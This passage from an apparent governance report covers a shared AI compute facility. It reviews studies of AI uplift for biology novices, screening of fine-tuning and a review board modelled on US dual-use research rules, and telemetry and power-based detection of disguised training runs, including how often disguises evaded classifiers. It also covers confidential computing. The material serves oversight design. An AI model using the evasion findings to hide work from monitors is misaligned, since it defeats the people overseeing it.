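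Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the other group. The AI group did better on most individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, though chance could explain the difference. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

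So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

Later work gives more specific reasons for caution. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chats in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* On a task that involved joining pieces of DNA, bad advice from the models caused part of the failure. The trial had recorded 56 of the AI group as requesting the right pieces, and because only 12 of them succeeded, the others seemed to lack practical skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their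 last attempt, which puts the success rate at 41 percent. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

AI already helps novices substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, and did better than experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. In 2025, such results predicted little about performance in the laboratory. METR (2026) notes that o3 had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions before the laboratory trial began. Automation may narrow the gap between computer and laboratory results. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot and corrected them when the software reported errors. The robot then assembled DNA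 successfully in all three attempts.

The trial also did not measure what trained biologists can do with AI. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that do parts of biological design on their own and let experts try far more designs than before. A biologist using a fine-tuned model may be more dangerous than a beginner using a general one.

Developers have not filled the gap. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, some with an early version of the company's Beam model and some with Kimi K3, an existing open model. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but the group was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Until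 someone publishes results for current models, the office should assume that these models could help substantially with pathogen work and keep its strictest controls for it.

### When the same model is free to download

Critics can object that this screening is pointless while strong models are free to download, and for removing refusals from a public model, they are largely right. Anyone the office refuses could download a model and strip its safeguards on a few of the 16 chips that the draft treaty leaves unsupervised. The office's refusal would delay a determined applicant by a few days at most.

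The argument that users could fine-tune a model elsewhere has less force when the facility hosts one that nobody can download. *TamperBench* estimates that open models trail closed ones by several months, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at about a year. If a company lends the facility a closed model, the facility may be the only place where outsiders can fine-tune it. The screening office is then responsible for what they make with it. The office should offer adapters at most and never let the model's weights leave the facility.

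Large tuning jobs are also harder to do outside the facility. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 chip-hours. A job of that size would take 50 hours on the whole facility but three and a half years on 16 chips. It would exceed the limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, but a job just within the limit would still take seven hours in the facility and six months on 16 chips. This delay matters less because an attacker could probably get much of the benefit from a smaller job. Most of the biology gains that Wallace and colleagues achieved came from removing refusals and training the model to use a browser.

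The controls should depend on what the applicant could do elsewhere. If the ministry wants to fine-tune a public model on maize, a brief check of the data and a test afterwards are enough. If the hospitals want to fine-tune a closed model on respiratory viruses, the office should send the project to the review board before training starts, keep the tuned model inside the facility and restrict it to named users.

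## Running a review board for dangerous projects

The hospitals' virus model goes to the review board because no rule can settle whether better vaccines justify the danger. American biologists have faced this kind of judgment since 2012 under rules for "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The rules have changed repeatedly, and at the end of 2026 the latest version is only partly in effect.

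### Two papers on bird flu

In late 2011 two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Both teams had found mutations that let the virus travel through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

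The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed the drafts. In December it voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The recommendation was not binding, and the board reversed it within four months.

The NSABB explained its reversal in *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). After reading revised papers and hearing a classified briefing, it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's with some corrections. The majority thought the mutations did not seem to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne, and that health officials could use the data to watch for dangerous strains. The other six members thought someone could soon misuse Fouchier's paper.

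Another reason, board member Ken Berns says in *One Study, Two Paths*, was that there was no good international way to send the missing details to people who needed them, and no agency wanted the job. The board concluded that reviewers should look for such dangers early in a project, before a paper is ready. For an AI facility, this means reviewing a model before training, because nobody can recall its weights once they have leaked.

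### The rules since 2012

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the main policies up to 2024. The last two rows of the table bring this history up to date.

| Date | Policy | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | federal policy | funders reviewed work that combined any of 15 agents (microbes or toxins) with any of seven effects, such as easier spread |
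| February 2013 | health department's H5N1 framework | set seven conditions for funding and moved the review above the funding agency |
| September 2014 | institutional policy | made universities and other institutions oversee such work themselves |
| October 2014 | funding pause | stopped some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS until a new policy was ready |
| May 2024 | combined policy | joined the rules on dual-use research with those on possible pandemic viruses |
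| May 2025 | executive order | suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and demanded a new policy in 120 days |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 |

One of the 2013 conditions allowed researchers to make a more transmissible virus only if natural evolution could also produce it. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the conditions. If nature is very unlikely to produce a virus, studying it brings little benefit, and the laboratory becomes the main way it could cause an outbreak. Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for omitting the condition.

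The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed his order the day before. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then withdrew its instructions for applying the policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). According to a separate Congressional Research Service report (2025), it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime. The White House missed its September deadline for the replacement (Reason, 2025) and published it more than ten months late.

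Under its new policy, the United States Government (2026) will not fund research that could seriously harm society and that either seeks any of seven outcomes in a biological agent or has a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include easier spread, resistance to treatment and evasion of immunity. Other projects that might produce such an outcome can receive funding after a review. The policy does not ban privately funded work.

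The government gave itself until 18 October to create a national review body and until 17 November to issue detailed guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own committees. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still told researchers to watch for guidance and described the flagged NIH projects as paused. The old policies have ended, but those projects are still waiting for the new review.

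Most AI work falls outside the policy, which prohibits purely computational research only if it involves an "entity of concern", such as an institution in a listed country. An American virologist with a federal grant should therefore ask the funder before starting a joint project with a Chinese institute in the pool. The policy also applies once somebody plans to make a virus that a model designed.

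### From self-report to decision

| Step | American biology since July 2026 | A pooled AI facility |
|---|---|---|
| trigger | any of seven outcomes, in any biological agent | a list of data and abilities |
| self-report | the lead researcher states in writing whether the project could have such an outcome | the applicant does the same, and the office checks the data |
| finding | a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution weighs risks and benefits | two board members write separate assessments |
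| plan to reduce risk | changes to the experiment, restricted access, cybersecurity | less data, less access, held-back weights, staged runs |
| decision | a national body makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable, and the funder decides | the board decides and the office carries out the decision |
| afterwards | a review at least once a year, and a halt if the risk grows | a new review when the data, model or users change |

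American researchers must use the plan to change the experiment so that the dangerous outcome does not occur. They cannot use it to get forbidden work approved. The AI board should take the same approach by first asking whether the applicant can get the useful result from a less dangerous model.

### How well biology review has worked

Few projects reach the highest level of review. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) treats the H5N1 papers as an exception. The health department's panel for possible pandemic viruses, created in 2017, reviewed only three projects in its first four years. Dangerous projects may be rare, but the advisory board, NSABB, also found that the rules' definitions could miss some risky research and that researchers and their institutions had too small a part in identifying it (*Rapport original du National Science Advisory Board for Biodefence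 des Etats Unis*, 2023, a French site's copy of the English report).

Reviewers depend heavily on what researchers tell them. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, had failed to report promptly that an altered bat coronavirus made mice in Wuhan sicker. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018. Under the new policy, the national body may audit up to 25 percent of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous, so a false statement has at least a three in four chance of not being audited.

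There is less evidence on how often committees disagree. In 2022 Boston University's biosafety committee approved an experiment that combined two strains of the Covid virus, and officials at an NIH institute that had funded the laboratory complained that the university had not told them about it. The 2012 vote gives a rough idea of how much the choice of reviewers matters. A panel of five drawn at random from the 18 voters would have had an 18 percent chance of a majority against publishing Fouchier's paper. For a panel of nine, the chance falls to 7 percent.

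Review has also caused long delays. The 2014 pause lasted more than three years. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the government halted 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is odd that it made up so much of a list of pandemic dangers. In the same article, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control, says the 2026 policy could prove too loose or too strict.

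### A trigger list for AI projects

Biologists could start from lists of dangerous microbes that governments already regulated. There is no agreed list of hazardous AI experiments, and a list of training methods would not help, since the same method can produce a maths tutor or a hacking tool. It makes more sense to list kinds of data or work, together with the abilities that would make them dangerous:

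| Data or work | Ability that sends the project to the board |
|---|---|
| genes, proteins or laboratory results for agents that harm people, animals or crops | predicting or designing any of the seven outcomes in the American policy |
| toxic chemicals | designing new poisons or ways to make known ones |
| software flaws and network attacks | breaking into real systems with little human help |
| simulations of explosions, missiles or nuclear materials | improving a weapon |
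| large groups of agents doing AI research | finding better general-purpose training methods |

A project would go to the board if it matched both columns of a row. The first column is easy to check, but the second requires judgement. The board could borrow the American test, which requires experts to see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, not just a technical possibility. Without such a limit, any model trained on proteins might qualify for review.

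The American government replaced its list of agents with a general test of consequences so that unfamiliar threats would not escape review. But researchers may struggle to predict how officials will apply that test. The AI board can use a list to select projects for review, then judge those projects by their consequences. It should also be able to add an item to the list as soon as a new danger appears. The addition would lapse after six months unless the members confirmed it.

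### Tiers, deadlines and conditions

Sending every flagged project to the full board would bury it in routine work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a similar remedy for ordinary laboratory safety, with less paperwork for low-risk research and stronger local committees. The facility could use four tiers:

| Tier | Who decides | Deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| no match with the list | screening office | 2 working days | the ministry's maize adviser |
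| doubtful match | two board members | 10 working days | a model of plant proteins with some crop viruses in its data |
| clear match | full board | 30 working days | the hospitals' model of respiratory viruses |
| emergency | three board members, then the full board | 72 hours | a vaccine project during an outbreak |

If 60 doubtful and 15 clear cases arrive each year, and a reader needs one day for the first kind and three for the second, nine members would spend

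60 x 2 x 1 + 15 x 9 x 3 = 525 days,

or about 58 days each. The facility would have to pay them, since few scientists could give that much time for nothing.

When the board misses a deadline for reviewing a dangerous job, it should publish the case as late, and the applicant should keep its place in the queue for chips. The facility should not automatically admit the job.

The board can often make a dangerous project safe enough to approve. It can remove the most dangerous part of the data, let users query the model without access to its weights, or keep the weights in the facility. It can also divide a run into stages and require the model to pass a test before each new stage.

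These conditions have to work much faster than their equivalents in biology. An American scientist whose project turns out to be forbidden must stop and report it within 24 hours. The hypothetical facility can perform 3.5 x 10^23 FLOP in that time, which is more than its updated run ceiling. A yearly inspection would be even less useful.

The board's approval should therefore cover a particular dataset, starting model, group of users and amount of computation. Staff can take a digital fingerprint of the approved data and weights, and the software that starts jobs can reject any files that do not match. Applicants would need a new review to change any of these, or to export weights that the board had said must stay in the facility. They should be free to edit their code without a new review, because researchers fix mistakes in it every day. However, edited code may do something the board never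 approved, and staff can find that only by checking the job itself.

### Who sits on the board

According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the American advisory board has places for 25 voting members, from microbiologists to police and publishing experts, and 15 government agencies attend without a vote. A board that size is too large to make a decision every few weeks. Nine members would be more practical, and the 2012 vote suggests they would be less erratic than five.

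Four of the nine board members could be technical experts, two in AI and two in biology. Two could be security specialists. The remaining three could come from regions with little AI industry and would know, for example, which diseases hospitals there need to study. Chemists or nuclear physicists would replace the biologists in cases that required their expertise. No country should have more than two members, and governments should not tell members how to vote. If members served staggered three-year terms, three seats would change each year.

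Members should step aside if they have worked for, invested in or recently published with the applicant or a direct competitor. They must do so before they receive the file, because a competitor could learn a great deal by reading it. Each seat needs an alternate with the same expertise, or recusal could remove the only virologist from a virus case. Sharing the applicant's nationality should not alone disqualify a member. The pool should publish members' names and financial interests, although this makes it easier for spies to approach them. NIH (2026) proposes that American institutions keep a current list of their biosafety committee's members online.

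Secret evidence is harder to handle than it was in 2012, when a single government could brief its own advisers. American intelligence officers will not show their sources to a Chinese board member, nor will Chinese officers show theirs to an American. If the board ignored all secret warnings, it might admit someone whom a member state knew to be dangerous, but if it accepted them without seeing the evidence, any large member could block a rival by claiming to have some. A reasonable compromise is to let a secret warning delay a user or project for 30 days. After that, the board could refuse only on evidence that every voting member had read. The host or supplier state might still block the work under its own law, but it would have to do so in its own name.

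Recusals can leave an even number of voters, which makes ties possible. If a tie counted as refusal, four members voting together could stop any project. Counting it as approval would let a virus model run even though half the voters opposed it. After a tie, members should first vote on a version of the project with stricter conditions. If they tie again, an alternate drawn by lot could decide, provided the alternate is not American, Chinese or from the applicant's country. The job would not run until the tie was resolved.

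Letting dangerous weights leave the facility should require six votes out of nine, because nobody can reverse the release. Fouchier's paper, which received 12 votes out of 18, would have just met that two-thirds threshold.

### One project from submission to decision

Suppose that a South African public health institute wants to design better flu vaccines. It asks to fine-tune a closed protein model with 3 billion parameters, which a company has lent to the facility. Its data consist of 2 million viral proteins, each about 500 tokens long, and laboratory measurements of how mutations affect the virus. Ten passes through the proteins come to 10^10 tokens, so the job needs at most about

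6 x (3 x 10^9) x 10^10 = 1.8 x 10^20 FLOP.

On 100 chips, that takes 75 minutes.

On day 1, the institute says its project could not have a dangerous outcome because it only makes vaccines. The office refers the project anyway, because the data match the list and someone could misuse the model in the same way as the hospitals' model.

**Day 3.** One board member advises a company with a competing flu vaccine. She steps aside before the file goes out, and her alternate takes the case.

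On day 5, a member state warns that one of the seven named users has worked for a weapons laboratory, but will not show the board any evidence. The board withholds his account for 30 days and continues with the rest of the project.

**Day 15.** Two members deliver their assessments. The virologist supports predictions about strains close to circulating ones, which would help the institute choose vaccines. She opposes letting the model design surface proteins unlike anything in nature, for the reason behind the "No Blue Sky" principle. She also sees no need for the institute's measurements of how easily flu spreads between animals.

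The AI specialist points out that a refusal might achieve little, because the institute could train a public model of the same size on the same data in about eight hours on 16 unsupervised chips. The resulting model would probably be weaker, but nobody would monitor how people used it.

**Day 22.** The institute agrees to remove the measurements of spread and to restrict the designs. It still asks to take the finished adapter back to South Africa.

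**Day 30.** The board rejects that request by 6 votes to 3, then approves the project by 7 votes to 2 on these conditions:

- The adapter stays in the facility, and only the six cleared users may question it.
- Training stops after the first tenth of the run and continues only if the model passes a test for dangerous abilities.
- A specialist checks each design before it leaves.
- The institute orders DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.
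- The institute needs a new review to add another family of viruses.

The first tenth of the run takes seven and a half minutes, so the board has to choose the test and the passing score before training begins. It also has to write the DNA condition into the contract, because the U.S. DNA screening policy applies only to federal grantees (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

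Four months later, a new coronavirus starts to spread and the institute asks to add the virus's proteins. Three board members approve the run within 72 hours under the same conditions. The full board then has 30 working days to confirm their decision or withdraw the adapter.

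## Checking what a running job is doing

Staff in the control room would see the South African institute's flu job as 100 chips busy for 75 minutes. They could read every version of the institute's edited code to check that it still does what the board approved, but applicants would object and a small change is easy to miss. It takes less work to compare what the applicant declared with the chip-hours, electricity and memory the job uses and the data its chips exchange.

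In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early scheme of this kind. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep enough records to prove to an inspector which training run had produced them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed using data that cloud companies mostly hold already, including billing records and the power and network readings they take to maintain their machines. Customers would declare what a large job was for, software would check the declaration against the readings, and staff would follow up on unclear cases.

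If an applicant has declared a training job, staff need to count its FLOP, because it will look like training whatever its size. If the applicant has declared inference or a weather simulation, staff need to check whether the job is actually training.

### Counting the FLOP a job really used

Chip-hours give an upper limit. The Brazilian crop company booked 216,000 of them. At top speed its chips could do

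216,000 x 3,600 x 10^15 = 7.8 x 10^23 FLOP.

The company declared about 3 x 10^23, assuming that the chips reach 40 percent of their top speed. If its engineers got them to 70 percent, the run would be 1.75 times as large for the same bill.

Counters inside the chips can help narrow down what a job is doing. Ansari notes that H100s already count operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Even an honest applicant's operation count will not match the declaration exactly. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can raise the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. Other programs are badly written and leave chips idle. Baker and colleagues point out that honest operators may then be unable to account for all their chip time, and suggest that inspectors help them run more efficiently. In a shared facility,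 that help would also free chips for the next applicant.

Electricity looks like a good independent check, because every operation uses some. It turns out to be a weak one, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They measured the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. With 16-bit numbers it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on which numbers the chip was multiplying. An inspector who sees only the total has to allow for the expensive case. If the declared work was really cheap, the difference could pay for hidden work in a shorter number format, at as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation. Uncertainty about the power the chip draws apart from its calculations leaves room for hidden work equal to another 0.26 of its capacity. When the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's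 capacity, the hidden work that the meter cannot rule out comes to

0.42 x (2.19 - 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

times that capacity. (It can exceed 1 because the chip works faster on shorter numbers.) This is a worst case, and the most that Kimpson and colleagues managed to hide in practice was 0.41.

An inspector who re-ran the declared work at a known clock speed could lower the limit on hidden work from 1.16 to about 0.34. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's background power reduced it to 0.059. Even that is too loose for a shared facility that could do 3.2 x 10^26 FLOP in a year at top speed. If 0.059 held for its H100s, up to 1.9 x 10^25 FLOP could go unexplained, nearly enough to train GPT-4. The office should account for computing with chip-hours and counters, and use electricity measurements only to spot large discrepancies.

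### Why training leaves a different trace

Training and inference both run text through the model in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chips work back from the error to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass accounts for four of the six operations that training requires per parameter and token, so training on a token takes three times as much computation as running inference on it.

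The chips then update the weights by writing the new values into memory. This step mostly moves data, so their power draw dips briefly. In a large run, the chips also have to exchange results before any of them can continue, so the whole group's power draw rises and falls together, roughly once a second. A service that answers users usually doesn't show this regular pattern, because requests arrive irregularly and the software keeps regrouping them.

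### Three experiments from 2026

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether the readings Nvidia chips already report are enough to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flowing in and out. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, including the H100. Training accounted for 867 runs, almost half of them disguised as something else. The rest were 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as physics simulations and video rendering.

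A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, then labelled 30-second stretches of these recordings with 98.2 percent accuracy. It recognised 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else as training. Taking the readings did not slow the jobs down, whereas a more detailed profiling tool would make them at least 13 times slower. The classifier needed to follow each job over time because a single snapshot would have confused some other work with training. In a separate test on an H100, 35 percent of 286 non-training set-ups had the same balance of arithmetic and memory traffic as training.

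Disguised training was sometimes much harder to recognise. In the hardest tests, where the evader had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier and used a disguise the new version had never seen, detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent. The classifier recognised at least 99.6 percent of disguised runs that used several chips at once. That is encouraging for a pool, where large runs are the main concern, but Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight chips. They also left out services that answer many users at once, which would be among the facility's most common jobs. The office would have to measure its own error rates before relying on theirs.

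In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, the H100's successor, and took no readings from the chip itself. They recorded 930 five-second traces of real workloads, which covered 17 open models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The weight update was the clearest sign of training. The probe took ten million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95 percent at 1/256 of that rate, so cheaper equipment might be enough.

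They also recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. When tested on each disguise after being trained on the others, the classifier detected three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, and adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent.

The loss of speed matters as much as the detection rate. On 2,000 chips, a hidden run as large as the updated ceiling of 2.7 x 10^23 FLOP would take about four days. If it were slowed by 69 percent, it would take nearly 13 days, which would give the office three times as long to notice it.

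However, Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip, and each of their training traces contained at least one complete weight update. A large run that updates its weights less often would need a longer trace. Their inference jobs read prompts but didn't generate text, and generating text is most of what a coding assistant does.

A meter on the whole building would be much simpler than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the once-a-second beat of training in a data centre's power draw. They simulated the readings because owners keep real ones private. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms held to 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

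The best disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still detected 87 percent of the runs. The disguise made training less efficient without slowing the chips. In a small experiment, the model needed 93 percent more computation to learn as much.

The method detects a regular beat, but permitted fine-tuning produces one too, so in a facility with dozens of declared training jobs, a meter on the whole building would raise alarms all day. The office could learn more from a meter on the circuit that feeds chips reserved for inference, such as the software company's 2,000. Even there, a large batch of questions processed together could resemble training. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the beat of real training, although the facility would know where its own batteries are.

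### Three hundred false alarms

Suppose that applicants submit 10,000 jobs declared as something other than training, and ten of them are hidden training runs. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, staff would get

9,990 x 0.0306 = 306 false alarms

and about ten true ones. Only one alarm in 32 would be real, although the classifier is right 98 percent of the time, because honest jobs outnumber hidden runs by a thousand to one. If the ten used the hardest disguises, the office might catch only four to nine of them, with just as many false alarms. Heim and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that an error rate of even 5 percent might be too high.

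The true number of false alarms could be very different, because the 3.06 percent refers to 30-second stretches, not whole jobs. A job that lasts a day contains 2,880 such stretches, and at that rate about 88 of them would look like training. If a single stretch were enough to trigger an alarm, nearly every long job would trigger one. The office should respond only when most of an hour looks like training. That would remove stray errors, but a legitimate program that resembles training will probably do so for the whole hour and still cause a false alarm.

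### From alarm to inspection

The office should not stop a job on a single alarm that is probably false. It can begin with checks that cost the user nothing:

| Step | What the office does | What happens to the job |
|---|---|---|
| second test | studies a longer recording, a separate power probe and the traffic between chips | it keeps running |
| question | asks the user to explain the readings | it keeps running, but files it creates cannot leave the facility |
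| pause | saves the job's progress and stops it | it can resume from the same point |
| inspection | examines the code and re-runs a sample of the work | it resumes, or the office ends it |

Suppose the second test catches 95 percent of hidden runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest jobs. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test, the 306 false alarms shrink to about 15, and nine or ten of the true alarms remain. Staff would then question about 25 users. At half a day per case, that would take about 12 days, compared with 158 days for everyone the first test flagged. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both tests use power readings and may misclassify the same unusual program.

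The time a user gets to answer should depend on how fast the job could do harm. One rule would give the user a tenth of the time the job would need to reach the run ceiling. The user would get about nine hours for a job on 2,000 chips, nearly eight days for one on 100 chips, and less than two hours for one that filled the facility. This rule does not work for hazardous fine-tuning, which can finish in minutes. If the job uses a closed model or data that the review board has restricted, the office should pause it as soon as the second test confirms the alarm.

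A weather forecast that resumes after a two-day pause is worthless, and pausing the ministry's adviser would cut farmers off from it. The office should inspect jobs like these while they run, and pause them only if the danger is serious. Users whose jobs it pauses by mistake should get their chip-hours back. If a legitimate program keeps setting off alarms, staff can record its normal trace and stop asking about them, but only for that exact version of the code.

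Alarm counts don't include the runs the office misses. Managers could check for missed runs by planting disguised training jobs of their own without telling the staff on duty. This would also show whether anyone still follows up on the alarms. For years, nobody asked whether anyone was following up on the logs of exported supercomputers.

### Who controls the sensors

A chip's own readings pass through software, and whoever controls that software could invent readings or replay ones recorded from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if this is impossible, which they say would require a tamper-proof path for the readings, a digital signature on each reading, and proof that the monitoring program is the approved one. Readings from a probe on the power cable don't pass through that software, but someone has to guard the probe.

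Checking a running job is much harder in somebody else's data centre, where the owner controls the operating system, the clock speeds and the cables, and an inspector needs permission to attach anything. In a pooled facility, the office runs the machines and applicants control only their own programs. An applicant could forge the readings only by breaking into the facility's systems or bribing someone who works there.

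The office can also do things that an outside inspector cannot. It can fix the clock speed of its chips, which makes re-running a sample of the declared work far more informative. According to Kimpson and colleagues, an outside inspector cannot currently confirm the clock speed. The office can also run known jobs on its own chips to learn what those jobs' traces look like. Energy measurements on four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2 to 3 percent, so what staff learn from one chip should mostly apply to others of the same model.

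Ten thousand probes would be expensive, but the facility doesn't need that many. If it fitted them to a random tenth of its chips and kept the choice secret, a job on eight chips would have a 57 percent chance of using at least one of them:

1 - 0.9^8 = 0.57.

For a job on 100 chips, the chance is above 99.99 percent. Power meters on whole servers would provide further information. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one of their computers into a power meter and found that several disguises made its ordinary processor work unusually hard. The meter picked up this extra work, which was absent from the AI chip's readings.

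Even if the facility owns the sensors, its members may not be able to trust the people who run them. A government that suspects the staff of favouring a rival is in the same position as the outside inspector. Inspectors from at least two states should therefore seal the probes together and keep their own copies of the results, though not necessarily of the raw traces, which can reveal details of an applicant's model.

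### Same trace, different purpose

Suppose two teams each fine-tune the same protein model on 100 chips for 75 minutes. One wants to predict which tumours will respond to a drug, and the other wants to find a deadlier toxin. Their chips do the same multiplications, fill the same amount of memory and update the weights at the same intervals. Readings from the chips show that both jobs are training and how large they are, but staff cannot tell from them which job is producing the weapons model.

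Inference raises a similar problem, because the chips would be equally busy whether the software company's agents were writing a hospital booking system or developing a better method of training AI. The readings also wouldn't reveal a run that several applicants had split between them, because each part would look exactly like the training its applicant had declared.

Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider could not verify which data or model a job used without seeing the customer's code or data. They hoped confidential computing, in which the chip keeps a job encrypted even from the machine's operator, would eventually let customers prove a single fact about a job without revealing the rest. Until that works reliably, staff who want to know what a model is for will have to look at the applicant's files or test the finished model.

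## Protecting applicants' code, data and weights

Staff need to examine files that may have taken an applicant years to produce. The company that lent the facility a closed protein model takes the largest risk, because the model's 3 billion weights occupy about 6 gigabytes and would fit on a memory stick.

| What the applicant exposes | Who sees it | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|
| application form | the office, and member governments if they receive the customer list | which product comes next and who pays for it |
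| code | staff who check it | unpublished training methods |
| training data | staff who search it | laboratory results, patients' records |
| review file | nine board members and their alternates | what experts think the project could achieve |
| readings from a running job | the control room and inspectors | the model's size and training schedule |
| weights | anyone with an administrator's access to the disks | the whole model |

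The most obvious threat to an applicant's code, data and weights is a rival company. Board members with ties to a competitor step aside, but that rule does not cover a member who joins the competitor a year later. Intelligence services are harder to keep out because member governments will help choose the staff. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A facility that employs American and Chinese staff should expect both governments to try something similar. Staff might also sell or lose a copy of an applicant's files, and another applicant's program could read anything the facility forgets to erase from shared disks.

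### Encrypting a running job

Ordinary encryption protects a file only until a computer uses it. Confidential computing also protects it during the calculation:

1. The server starts a sealed virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that the facility's administrators never receive.
2. The hardware records which software has loaded and signs a statement about it, using a key that the manufacturer built in. This is attestation.
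3. The applicant's own computer checks the signature and compares the software with the version it expects.
4. The applicant then sends the key that unlocks its data and weights.

Models can now run under this protection with little loss of performance. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with and without it on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With protection on, well-configured models produced 1 to 3 percent less output, while badly configured software produced 30 to 40 percent less. Training with 16-bit numbers took 10 to 13 percent longer because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent one another. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports losses of 13 to 27 percent when running models on the newer B300, though changing a single setting recovered more than half of one of those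 losses.

Both teams work for companies in this business, and neither measured a job spread over several servers. The Brazilian crop company's 300 chips would take up 38 servers. If training took 13 percent longer, its 30-day run would take about four more days, and the real delay could well be longer.

In April 2026, Ansari judged that confidential computing on AI chips still needed research before governments could rely on it, partly because it did not cover jobs on several chips. The tests on the B200 and B300 have overtaken that objection for a single server. Other weaknesses remain, and Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, list them for AMD's version:

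- The applicant has to trust the manufacturer. On one early generation of chips, researchers extracted the secret behind the signatures, so they could forge attestations.
- Someone with physical possession of the machine can attach equipment to it and break the protection.
- The operator can still see when the sealed machine is working and for how long.
- Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. A program with a backdoor gets a valid signature too.

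Physical access is a bigger problem for a pool than for a commercial data centre, because the people who can open the servers may work for rival states. A Chinese applicant would also have to trust American chip makers. Baker and colleagues think attackers could probably break current versions of confidential computing. Yin and Wang found another gap on the B300, where the signed evidence omits the settings of the switches that connect the chips. Confidential computing therefore protects well against another applicant or a curious administrator, but poorly against a government with access to the hardware. Guards and cameras from at least two states would still have to watch the server room.

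### Tests that return only pass or fail

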